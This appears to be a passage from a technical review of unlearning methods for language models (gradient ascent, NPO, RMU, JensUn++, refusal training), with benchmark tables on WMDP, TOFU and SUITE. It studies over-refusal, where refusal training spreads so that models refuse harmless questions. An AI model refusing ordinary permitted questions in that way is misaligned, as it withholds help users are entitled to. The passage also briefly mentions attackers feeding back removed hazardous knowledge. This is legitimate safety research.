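| Away from anchors, 0.0100 | 29.3 | 57.2 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
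| Towards anchors, 0.0067 | 49.7 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 53.9 |
| Towards anchors, 0.0100 | 30.6 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| Towards anchors, 0.0133 | 28.1 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 32.6 |

At a strength of 0.0100, pushing the forgotten text away from the anchors and pushing it towards them gave about the same forgetting and MMLU score. But pushing away reduced scores on both boundary tests to the level of guessing, while pushing towards the anchors mostly preserved them. Where the forgotten text ends up therefore affects performance on nearby harmless questions, and MMLU scores don't show this effect.

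In the last two rows, increasing RA²'s force by a third lowered WMDP accuracy by 2.5 points but also lowered the WMDP→MMLU score by 12 points, to only about 3 points above RMU's 29.4. RA²'s lead depends on using the right amount of force, so anyone tuning it should check a boundary test as well as MMLU.

Tuning NPO also narrows the gap. A tuned NPO model in Ling and colleagues' appendix scored 45.3 on WMDP→MMLU and 54.5 on perturbed MMLU, with WMDP accuracy at 29.9. It beat RA² on mixed prompts at about the same level of forgetting, although its plain MMLU score fell to 54.2. Its perturbed MMLU score was also far above those Dang and colleagues reported for NPO, so a poor result from one NPO model is weak evidence about NPO in general. Combining NPO with RA²'s anchors and retain term did better than either method alone, scoring 49.1 on WMDP→MMLU, 57.8 on perturbed MMLU and 57.3 on plain MMLU.

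RA²'s advantage over RMU is smaller in free-form answers. On 500 mixed prompts, word overlap with the correct answer was 27.9 for the unmodified model, 21.0 for RA² and 18.1 for RMU. On Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, RA² lost 22 points on WMDP→MMLU (73.0 to 50.6), though RMU lost 28. So RA² reduces the damage near the boundary but leaves much of it.

### Facts that the user supplies

A user may also give the model text it was supposed to forget. Suppose a developer makes a model forget a copyrighted book, and a reader then pastes in a chapter and asks about it. The model shouldn't recite the book from memory, but it should still be able to answer questions about the pasted chapter.

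Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, call this ability *contextual utility*. They unlearned 5 per cent of TOFU's invented authors by six methods, then asked about those authors with and without a passage that contained the answer. A second model judged the answers from 0 to 1. To repair the damage, they added a *context term* to the training objective:

average KL(altered model ‖ original model), over forget questions shown with their passages

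This term trains the altered model to behave like the original whenever the passage is present. Each table cell gives the score without the term, then with it.

| Model and method | Answers from memory (lower is better) | Answers with passage (higher is better) | Model Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
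| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.59 → 0.57 |

Without the context term, RMU on Gemma had the highest Model Utility of the Gemma rows in the table, but it answered none of the questions correctly when the passage it was given contained the answer. One passage said that an author grew up in Karachi. The NPO model answered Tokyo, and the RMU model kept repeating "sb".

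The repaired scores are probably a little too high, because the context term trains on the same forget questions and passages that the main test uses. When Peng and colleagues tried longer passages with irrelevant or contradictory material, the scores fell, but models trained with the term still did much better than models trained without it. The term made NPO slightly worse at forgetting, as the table's first column shows.

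Whether to use this method depends on what the model is meant to forget. Peng and colleagues propose it for harmless but protected content, such as books and personal records. For hazardous knowledge, a developer might prefer that the model fail, because an attacker could supply part of a protocol and ask the model to work with it.

### Searching for holes

All the tests so far start from a guess about where the damage will be. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for it instead. They define a *knowledge hole* as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, and whose answer is not in the forget set.

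Their simpler search takes keywords from the forget set and has a language model write harmless questions around them. If a forget example says to mix two substances to make a bomb, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. A judge model then scores the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually means gibberish or a fragment. After RMU removed biosecurity knowledge, MMLU fell from 58.5 to 57.4, but 46 per cent of the 105 keyword questions got the lowest score, up from none before unlearning. With NPO, which removed a different set of harmful answers, MMLU didn't fall, but 32 per cent of 161 questions got the lowest score. With gradient ascent and a KL retain term, the share was 75 per cent.

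The other search uses reinforcement learning. A second language model writes questions and earns the highest reward when a valid question makes the unlearned model produce gibberish. Of the 75 questions this search kept for RMU, 98.7 per cent got the lowest score. This figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, does not measure how often a user would meet such a failure, because Ko and colleagues kept those questions for having produced gibberish. The failure rate on the keyword questions is more informative because they were written without reference to any particular unlearned model.

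Repairing the model's performance on these harmless questions also brought back harmful answers. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent, training on retained data and random answers to forget prompts, and trained it to match the original model on the questions they had found. This removed the lowest scores on the keyword questions, but 90 per cent of the model's answers to the harmful prompts were harmful again. When they trained it only on answers to the found questions, without matching the original model's full output distribution, 10 per cent were harmful.

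Ko and colleagues also tried starting over from the original model with the found questions in the retain set. Over three rounds, the share of keyword questions with the lowest score went from 38.5 per cent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6, and the search found new failures each time. They take this as a sign that fixing some failures causes others. But they kept the retain set at 817 examples, so they removed 700 general questions to make room for the found ones, and that may have caused some of the new failures.

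Models that handle images may have similar problems. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of holes in their text answers and suggests that unlearning pictures of weapons might also make a model worse at recognising tools.

### SUITE: drawing the boundary before training

Peleg and colleagues put the boundary into the training data from the start. Their dataset, SUITE, covers four real topics: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to forget, and three kinds of question ask for each fact:

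- a direct question names the topic ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?");
- a reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic ("Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?");
- an indirect question leaves the name out ("After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?").

Indirect questions appear only in the test. Every question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to produce it.

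The retain questions come in 16 tiers of distance from the target. For *Challenger*, they range from the shuttle's other flights through the shuttle *Columbia* to unrelated accidents and missions. Other retain questions have the same form as a forget question ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?") or reuse a word from it (the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench), and some are general knowledge. The training set includes half of the questions in the 11 nearest tiers, and the five farthest tiers are used only for testing.

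SUITE is the broader training data described earlier, which raised gradient difference's retain score on the *Challenger* topic. The narrow set had only direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics. The table adds forgetting scores and four more methods, again with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn is the predecessor of JensUn++.

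| Method | Facts still recoverable, narrow set → SUITE (%) | Retain score, narrow set → SUITE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 16 → 4 | 24 → 45 |
| NPO | 96 → 12 | 41 → 40 |
| PDU | 92 → 36 | 40 → 47 |
| RMU | 100 → 100 | 47 → 50 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 46 → 49 |
| JensUn++ | 4 → 0 | 47 → 51 |

The original model could produce all 25 facts and had a retain score of 51. The better data helped forgetting even more than it helped retention. The model trained with NPO on the narrow set revealed only 16 per cent of the facts on direct questions but 92 per cent on reverse ones, so it had mostly learned to avoid one form of question. RMU didn't improve, and reverse questions still recovered 96 per cent of the facts. Each of the 25 facts is worth 4 points, so the difference between JensUn and JensUn++ on the narrow set is two facts.

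The same team wrote the training and test questions to the same plan, so training data from elsewhere would probably help less. As precautions, the team used different language models to write the training and test paraphrases, and did not train any method on questions from the far tiers.

### JensUn++

Peleg and colleagues also tested ten methods on SUITE at a range of learning rates. Their own method, JensUn++, had the best trade-off between forgetting and retention. It trains the model to answer forget questions with a refusal in the model's own style, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information", and to match the original model's probabilities on retain questions.

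It uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* for both parts. For distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, this is the average of KL(P ‖ M) and KL(Q ‖ M). Swapping P and Q doesn't change the result, which never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so the loss at any one token is bounded, unlike in gradient ascent. Half of the weight goes to the first token of the answer, because a wrong first token makes the rest of the answer go wrong.

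Three further changes deal with problems in earlier methods:

- Some training examples begin with part of the real answer and then switch to the refusal, so the model learns to stop even after it has started to answer.
- At each step, the method multiplies the forget loss by the size of the retain gradient divided by the size of the forget gradient. This keeps the two losses in balance throughout training.
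- Each retain question goes into training alongside a forget question of the same format, such as a fill-in-the-blank, so format alone can't tell the model when to refuse.

Peleg and colleagues then unlearned all four topics one after another in three models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share of recoverable facts fell from 95 to 3 per cent, and the retain score fell from 53.2 to 51.6. In Ministral-3-3B, the retain score fell from 53.1 to 50.1. The drop in retain score was between 1 and 3 points across the three models, and neither of the two 3B models answered any forget questions with gibberish.

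The average understates the loss near the target. On the closest tier of retain questions, JensUn++ lowered Llama's score from 44.0 to 38.7 and Ministral's from 38.7 to 29.3. NPO did much worse on the same data, lowering the scores to 24.0 and 25.3. The training data matter at least as much as the method, since JensUn++ scored zero on the closest tier after training on the narrow *Challenger* set.

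### Which retain examples protect best

More retain text of the same kind may not help much. Ling and colleagues cut RA²'s retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. MMLU went from 56.6 to 56.0, and WMDP→MMLU rose from 41.8 to 51.8. They give no forgetting scores for these runs, so the rise may only mean that the model forgot less. Still, there is no sign that the other 475 passages helped preserve performance.

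The weight of the retain term made a larger difference. When Ling and colleagues lowered it from 260 to 80, MMLU fell by 1.3 points and WMDP→MMLU by 13.7. A developer who chose the weight by looking at MMLU could easily set it too low.

No experiment here measures the separate effect of each kind of retain question in SUITE, so including all of them is safest. A developer can start by listing words that are common in the forget set and rare in the retain set, since these are the most likely triggers. For each word, the developer can write some harmless questions that use it in another sense, some that ask for other facts about the same person or thing, and some that reuse the forget question's phrasing for an unrelated subject. If users may legitimately supply the removed text, some prompts should include it. The developer should hold out part of each group from training as a test and compare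 the model's answers with the original model's.

Each retain question also needs checking against the list of facts to forget. A question about the shuttle's first flight is safe, but one about how many flights it completed before it was lost would teach the model part of what it should forget.

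## Suppressing the target: gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all train a model away from the target content without specifying what it should answer instead. They differ mainly in when they stop pushing the model away. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the answer's probability however unlikely it has become, NPO eases off as the answer becomes unlikely, and RMU moves the model's internal states to a fixed point.

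### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent minimises the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. If p is the probability the model gives to the answer it should forget, then

**gradient ascent loss = ln p**

This loss has no lower limit, so training never reaches a minimum. The loss is −2.3 when p is 0.1, −6.9 when p is 0.001 and −13.8 when p is one in a million.

The individual steps of gradient ascent don't shrink either. For a one-token answer with probability p, the slope of ln p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. This is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so gradient ascent pushes the logit down about ten times harder when the answer is already unlikely. Ordinary training has the same slope with the opposite sign, but it raises p, so the slope shrinks as the model learns. Each step of gradient ascent also raises every other token's logit in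 proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely alternatives gain the most, which may be one reason why damaged models so often repeat a single word.

The damage spreads to other questions because the model answers them with the same weights. *Negative Preference Optimization* calls the result catastrophic collapse. In its test on 5 per cent of TOFU's authors, Model Utility quickly dropped to zero, while Forget Quality rose briefly and then fell as well. The KL divergence from the original model on real-world questions rose sharply before the answers became gibberish, so it can serve as an early warning. With 1 per cent of the authors, Forget Quality peaked at the sixth training step, so training may need to stop very early, but the best stopping point followed no clear pattern across tasks.

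Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on retain answers:

**gradient difference loss = ln p(forget answer) − λ × ln p(retain answer)**

According to *GRU*, researchers usually set λ to 1, and the forget term still tends to dominate. As a hypothetical example, suppose training lowers the forget loss from −10 to −25 but ruins the retained answers, so that their loss rises from 1 to 10.4 per token. That is the loss of a model that guesses evenly among 32,000 tokens (ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4). With λ at 1, the total falls from −9 to −14.6, so the ruined model scores better on this objective. A larger λ gives the retain loss more weight, but a low enough forget loss can always outweigh it.

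*GRU* also measured the angle between the gradients of the forget and retain losses on TOFU. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the gradients became increasingly opposed while the retain loss rose. Gradient projection is meant to remove this conflict.

A model can collapse and still keep most of the knowledge it was meant to forget. Li and colleagues applied LLMU, which includes gradient ascent, to Zephyr-7B. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible, but it still answered 59.5 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 63.7 per cent before.

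### NPO

NPO comes from DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. NPO keeps only the dispreferred answer, which here is the one to forget. If p₀ is the probability the original model gave to that answer, and r = p/p₀, then

**NPO loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)**

This loss cannot fall below zero. The number β sets how soon the push eases off.

To find the strength of the push, differentiate the loss with respect to ln p. The original probability p₀ is fixed, so the derivative of r^β is β × r^β. The derivative of the whole loss is therefore (2/β) × β × r^β / (1 + r^β), which simplifies to

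**w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)**

The gradient ascent loss is ln p, so its derivative with respect to ln p is 1. The NPO gradient for an example is therefore the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by w. At the start, r is 1, so w is also 1 and the two methods have the same gradient.

Suppose the original model gave an answer a probability of 0.8, and β is 1. When the probability falls to 0.4, r is 0.5 and w is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. When it falls to 0.008, r is 0.01 and w is 0.02/1.01 ≈ 0.02, so the push is almost zero.

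In practice β is usually much smaller. At β = 0.1, the same two weights are 0.97 and 0.77, which is hardly any easing. NPO still works at this setting because p is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely, r is 10⁻²⁰ and w is about 0.02.

The weight therefore depends heavily on the length of the target text. When a one-token answer becomes ten times less likely, its weight at β = 0.1 is still 0.89, so NPO behaves much like gradient ascent. For a long passage, the weight can fall too soon. If each of 500 tokens becomes only 10 per cent less likely, the weight at β = 0.05 is already down to 0.13, although the model may still be able to reproduce most of the content.

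As β approaches zero, w approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. At ordinary values of β, NPO moves away from the original model far more slowly. *Negative Preference Optimization* proves, for a simple classifier under some conditions on the data, that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Each tenfold increase in steps multiplies the distance by about ten under gradient ascent but adds only a roughly fixed amount under NPO. On TOFU, NPO's Forget Quality levelled off after several passes, whereas gradient ascent's peaked and then crashed.

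NPO still damages other answers, partly because its early steps are close to gradient ascent. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace a further weakness to NPO's comparison with the original model. An answer that started with a probability of 0.9 and one that started at 0.001 both begin with a weight of 1, even though the model hardly knew the second answer. Some of the training therefore suppresses answers the model could barely produce, which presumably causes some of the damage.

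### What SimNPO changes

SimNPO, which Fan, Liu and colleagues propose instead, drops p₀ and corrects for length. Let q be the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Then

**SimNPO loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + e^γ × q^β)**

When γ is zero, SimNPO's weight is 2q^β / (1 + q^β), divided by the number of tokens. At β = 1, the weight before dividing by the number of tokens is 0.95 for an answer with q = 0.9 and 0.18 for one with q = 0.1. SimNPO therefore gives less weight to poorly known answers from the first step. On TOFU, it brought strongly memorised answers closer to the retrained reference model than NPO did.

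Without p₀, however, nothing in the forget loss ties the model to its original state. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that utility fell sharply even with a retain term. It also reports that γ is often zero, and that raising it strengthens forgetting but lowers utility. The version in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) has no retain term either, so nothing in the objective protects other answers.

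### RMU

RMU works on the model's internal states. As a model reads text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and the next layer takes that list as its input. RMU picks one layer and changes what it passes on. If h is a token's state at that layer and h₀ is the original model's state for the same token, then

**RMU loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on forget text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text**

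Here u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, c sets the length of the target vector, and α has the same role as λ.

The gradient of the forget loss with respect to a state h is 2(h − c·u), so each step pulls the states of forget text towards the target c·u, and the pull weakens as they get closer. Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

The size of the target states seems to matter more than their direction. An earlier version of the method steered forget text towards the states of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that the effect came from making the states larger, and that a random direction worked just as well. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU generally lowered the highest logit at each step on WMDP questions, so the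 model was less confident in its output.

The retain penalty needs a large weight because it starts at zero and squares small changes. A retain state that moves by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss before weighting, and 12 with an α of 1,200. By comparison, a forget state near zero contributes 6.5² ≈ 42 when c is 6.5.

RMU loses utility when harmless text produces internal states similar to those of forget text, because the same update then moves both. After RMU, Yi-34B's overall MMLU score fell only from 72.6 to 70.6, but its score on the virology questions fell from 57.2 to 22.3. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology text that might have protected the virology score. They used Wikipedia text instead, because RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text and couldn't restore the removed knowledge.

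**Choosing the layer.** Dang, Pham and colleagues kept c at 6.5 and tried RMU at different layers of Zephyr-7B. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, the states of forget text were shorter than 6.5, and training stretched them towards the target. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and training hardly changed their length.

Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces c with a multiple of the original state's length, usually five times. This made most layers usable. At layer 7, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 28.8 to 23.7, but it also lowered MMLU from 56.8 to 55.0. Guessing scores 25 on the biology questions, so less than 4 points of the extra forgetting is meaningful. Raising c in ordinary RMU similarly lowered scores on both tests.

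RMU needs different settings for different tasks. The first three rows below come from Li and colleagues. The other four come from *REVS* (2024), which adapts RMU to remove single sensitive tokens such as those in an email address.

| Model and target | Layer | c | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, WMDP | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Yi-34B, WMDP | 15 | 300 | 350 |
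| Llama-3-8B, social security numbers | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B, email addresses | 7 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| GPT-J-6B, social security numbers | 7 | 1,000 | 100 |
| GPT-J-6B, email addresses | 7 | 0.16 | 329 |

Even for the same model, the best c differed by a factor of a thousand or more between two kinds of personal data. A developer who copies published values is therefore likely to get either no forgetting or too much damage. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes three settings independently: c, the target layer and the layers that training updates.

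### What the retain term restores and what it costs

Zhong and colleagues ran all these methods on Zephyr-7B, several of them with and without retain data. The scores are percentages of correct answers on WMDP's biology questions, where lower is better, and on MMLU, where higher is better.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.70 | 58.12 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.65 | 25.25 |
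| Gradient ascent + KL retain term | 62.77 | 57.29 |
| NPO | 62.69 | 56.88 |
| NPO + KL retain term | 63.16 | 57.57 |
| SimNPO | 27.10 | 47.37 |
| RMU, no retain data | 25.84 | 25.50 |
| RMU with retain data | 31.89 | 57.18 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |

Without retain data, gradient ascent and RMU lowered both scores to the level of guessing. The models had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, so their WMDP scores are not evidence of complete forgetting.

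The KL term restored 32.0 of the 32.9 MMLU points that gradient ascent had lost, but it also undid 38.1 of the 39.1 points of forgetting on WMDP. The remaining 0.9-point fall is too small to distinguish from no forgetting. In RMU, the retain data restored 31.7 of 32.6 MMLU points and undid only 6.1 of 37.9 points of forgetting.

One likely reason is that RMU's pull fades once the forget text reaches its target, after which the retain penalty can repair other states. Gradient ascent's push does not fade, so a retain term strong enough to contain it may also prevent much forgetting. But each row shows only one setting, and a smaller weight on the KL term would probably have produced a result between the two extremes. When Wang and colleagues compared methods at roughly matched utility on TOFU, gradient ascent with a KL term did about as well as NPO.

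The same pattern appeared when Zhong and colleagues unlearned the raw text of the Harry Potter books from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Gradient ascent alone cut word overlap on retain questions from 84.29 to zero. With the KL term, that score was 78.67, but word overlap on the 500 forget questions was still 38.29, compared with 39.99 before unlearning.

The NPO model forgot almost nothing even without retain data, so the retain term can't be the cause. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may have been too low. It was 5 × 10⁻⁶, a sixth of the rate for gradient ascent, over the same three passes through the data. Ling and colleagues' tuned NPO model forgot far more of WMDP, so the method can work much better.

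SimNPO did make the model forget at that same low learning rate, in only two passes. This may be because SimNPO corrects for length, which keeps its weight on long passages from shrinking early, as NPO's can. The model lost almost 11 points on MMLU, far fewer than it lost with gradient ascent for a similar amount of forgetting.

Results also depend on the text. With the same learning rate and number of passes that destroyed the model on another subject, gradient ascent left it partly working on cybersecurity. Its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 43.68 to 33.77, and its MMLU score was 48.79.

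### The same settings on two models

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of model matters. The study used three methods to unlearn 5 per cent of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which had both been trained on them. Gradient difference and KL (gradient ascent with a KL retain term) had a retain weight of 1, while NPO had no retain term. Scores measure word overlap with the reference answer on 200 forget questions and 3,800 retain questions. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8 on the forget questions and 50.2 on the retain questions, and Qwen scored 43.6 and 43.4.

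| Model and method | Change on forget questions | Change on retain questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | −6.3 | −1.5 (−1.8 to −1.1) |
| Llama, KL | −2.0 | +0.3 (0.0 to 0.6) |
| Llama, NPO | −22.9 | −15.8 (−16.3 to −15.2) |
| Qwen, gradient difference | −22.7 | −11.3 (−11.8 to −10.9) |
| Qwen, KL | −26.8 | −24.3 (−24.7 to −23.8) |
| Qwen, NPO | −21.7 | −18.7 (−19.3 to −18.1) |

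The intervals for forgetting are wider because there are fewer questions. The interval is −25.2 to −20.6 for NPO on Llama and −29.0 to −24.8 for KL on Qwen. None of the intervals covers variation between training runs.

With identical settings, the KL method barely changed Llama but damaged Qwen more than any other method did. On Qwen, it lost 0.91 points on retained answers for every point forgotten. Gradient difference lost 0.50 on Qwen, and NPO lost 0.69 on Llama and 0.86 on Qwen. A retain weight of 1 is therefore only a starting point for each model, even with the same data and method.

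Forgetting was also uneven. After NPO, Qwen's word overlap fell from 51.0 to 1.7 on questions about an author's name, but only from 46.1 to 31.0 on questions about the author's parents. These groups have 10 and 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Lin and colleagues then turned the altered models into agents by giving them a store of written memories, a search tool or both. With both, the KL version of Qwen scored 36.9 on forget questions, up from 16.8 without them, and 63.0 on retain questions, up from 19.1. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore forgotten answers, but they also state that the memory store held no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the higher forget score may only mean that the model wrote better-formed sentences.

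The search tool by itself lowered scores on both kinds of question. Qwen gave an empty reply to between 24 and 58 per cent of questions, depending on the method and the question set. An empty reply scores zero on a forget question, which looks like successful forgetting. Unlearning may have damaged the models' ability to use tools, but Lin and colleagues did not test the original models with memory or search, so their results can't show whether it did.

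### Tuning λ

*Negative Preference Optimization* varied the weight λ from 0 to 5 while unlearning 10 per cent of TOFU's authors. Model Utility rose as λ increased, but Forget Quality rose only until λ reached about 2 and then fell. Larger forget sets needed larger weights, with λ set to 5 for half of the authors and 12 for 90 per cent.

A retain term can improve Forget Quality, even though it weakened forgetting on WMDP, because the two tests measure different things. Forget Quality is high when the model resembles a retrained one, which would answer questions about an unknown author in fluent sentences with wrong details. A moderate retain term helps preserve the fluent sentences while NPO removes the correct details. WMDP accuracy falls whenever the model picks wrong answers, even if it can no longer write a sentence.

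With AdamW, the usual training algorithm, λ mostly affects the direction of an update and the learning rate mostly affects its size, so a developer can tune them separately. When a model fails to forget, the developer can find out which one to change by repeating the training with λ at zero. If the model then forgets, the retain term was too strong, as with gradient ascent and KL on WMDP. If it still doesn't forget, the updates were too weak, as was probably the case with NPO.

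### Signs of failure and what to change first

| Sign | Likely cause | First change |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats one word or phrase, even on ordinary questions, after gradient ascent or gradient difference | Training went on too long | Go back to an earlier checkpoint; if none is good enough, raise λ |
| Gibberish on ordinary questions after NPO or SimNPO | The retain term is too weak or missing | Add a retain term or raise λ |
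| Gibberish on ordinary questions after RMU | The retain penalty is too weak for the chosen c | Raise α, then try a smaller c |
| No forgetting, but a run with λ at zero forgets | The retain term is too strong | Lower λ |
| No forgetting even with λ at zero | The updates are too small | Raise the learning rate |
| No forgetting with RMU | The states at that layer may already be longer than c | Measure their length, then raise c or use an earlier layer |

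It is normal for RMU to produce gibberish only on forget questions, and this matters only if the goal is a readable reply. NPO more often produces a fluent but made-up answer. For example, Lin and colleagues asked how the early life of Raven Marais, one of TOFU's fictional authors, shaped the author's style. Marais had a lawyer for a father and a zoologist for a mother, but after NPO, Qwen left out the parents and described a childhood spent between city and countryside. No value of λ will turn such an answer into "I don't know", because none of these losses specifies a reply to give instead.

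## Teaching the model to refuse

Refusal training teaches the model to replace the forgotten answer with a specific reply, such as "I don't know" or "I can't help with that". *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* argues that developers should specify both which questions the model must refuse and how it should respond to them. Training the model to give the reply is easy, but it is much harder to make it refuse only the right questions.

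### Refusing or inventing an answer

A model that no longer gives the true answer may make one up. In an example from Peleg and colleagues, a model that had unlearned Britney Spears's conservatorship through NPO wrongly named a leaked sex tape as the defining incident of her 2007 crisis. A model trained with JensUn++, which teaches refusal, replied that it could not verify the information. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, across all four SUITE topics, the share of gibberish replies to questions about the material to be forgotten was 25 per cent under NPO, 84 per cent under gradient difference and zero under JensUn++.

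An open refusal avoids the invented answers that a model would give if it matched the retrained reference model. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o classed 74 per cent of a retrained model's answers to TOFU's forget questions as invented. For example, one fictional author's father was a civil engineer and his or her mother was unemployed, but the retrained model said the parents were a makeup artist and a research scientist. If the author were real, people might believe this, and the author might have to publish the true facts to correct it.

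But refusing also makes the model less like a retrained one. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay What Matters*, compared methods on the task of forgetting 1 per cent of TOFU's authors. The retrained model's replies had a word overlap of 0.41 with the forgotten answers, compared with 0.18 after supervised refusal training and 0.26 after DPO. For a developer who wants equivalence with retraining, that gap is an error. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that TOFU's retrained model still reveals many target facts, because it can infer them from patterns in the remaining data. The paper therefore accepts the gap and aims for the least leakage instead.

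### Supervised and preference training

The simplest method replaces each answer in the forget set with a refusal and trains the model on it as usual, so the forget loss is −ln p(refusal). Yuan and colleagues pick each refusal at random from 100 wordings. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also uses 100 wordings, to stop the model from relying on one phrase.

DPO trains the model to rank a refusal above the true answer:

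**DPO loss = ln(1 + (a/s)^β)**

Here a is the true answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and s is the same ratio for the refusal. The DPO loss depends only on a/s, so making the refusal 100 times more likely lowers the loss as much as making the answer 100 times less likely. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

Supervised refusal training has the opposite weakness because it leaves the true answer nearly as probable as before. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that such a model may stop revealing the true answer in its replies but still select it when given options. To prevent this, the paper adds an NPO-style penalty to only the words that carry the answer, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) combines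 refusal training with a different suppression method. When the task was to forget 10 per cent of TOFU's authors, the combination raised the forgetting score from 61 to above 80 with no loss of utility.

### Why refusals spread

Every forget example trains the model to give the same short reply, so the model can lower its loss by refusing more often in general, without learning what the refused questions have in common.

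As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose three features can raise a refusal's logit: the text is a question, it concerns a writer, and it names Stephen King. Every forget question has all three, so training raises their contributions equally. If the logit has to rise by 6, each feature contributes 2. A question about J. K. Rowling shares the first two features, so its logit rises by 4, which multiplies the odds of refusal by e⁴ ≈ 55. A question about Julius Caesar shares only the first, so its logit rises by 2. Training on retain questions lowers the contributions of any features they share with the forget questions. If it cancels those contributions completely, and every question starts with a 2 per cent chance of refusal, the chances after training are as follows:

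| Training questions | Stephen King | J. K. Rowling | Julius Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget questions only | 89% | 53% | 13% |
| Plus unrelated questions | 89% | 29% | 2% |
| Plus unrelated questions and other writers | 89% | 2% | 2% |

Real retain terms cancel less than this, partly because they average the loss over the whole answer. For example, a model might give each token of a correct 20-token answer a probability of 0.9. If refusal training lowers the first token's probability to 0.3 and raises that of the first token of "I don't know" to 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely token will refuse every time, but the retain loss will rise by only ln(3)/20 ≈ 0.055 per token.

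This may explain what Yuan and colleagues saw on TOFU. With supervised refusals and an ordinary retain term, correct answers to retain questions stayed about as probable as before, but word overlap fell almost as fast on retain questions as on forget questions, because the model was refusing most of both. They therefore proposed a retain term that compares the two replies directly:

**answer preservation loss = (1/β) × ln(1 + (p(refusal)/p(answer))^β)**

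The term has little effect until the model starts to refuse retain questions. With β = 1, its strength is p(refusal) / (p(refusal) + p(answer)), which is 0.01 when the answer is 99 times as likely as the refusal and 0.9 when the refusal is nine times as likely as the answer.

### Evidence of over-refusal

Yuan and colleagues tested this by making Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people. They used 20 others as the retain set and another 20 for testing. The last four columns are on a scale from 0 to 1.

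| Training | Utility on similar people | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Refusals + retain answers | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DPO + retain answers | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Refusals + answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

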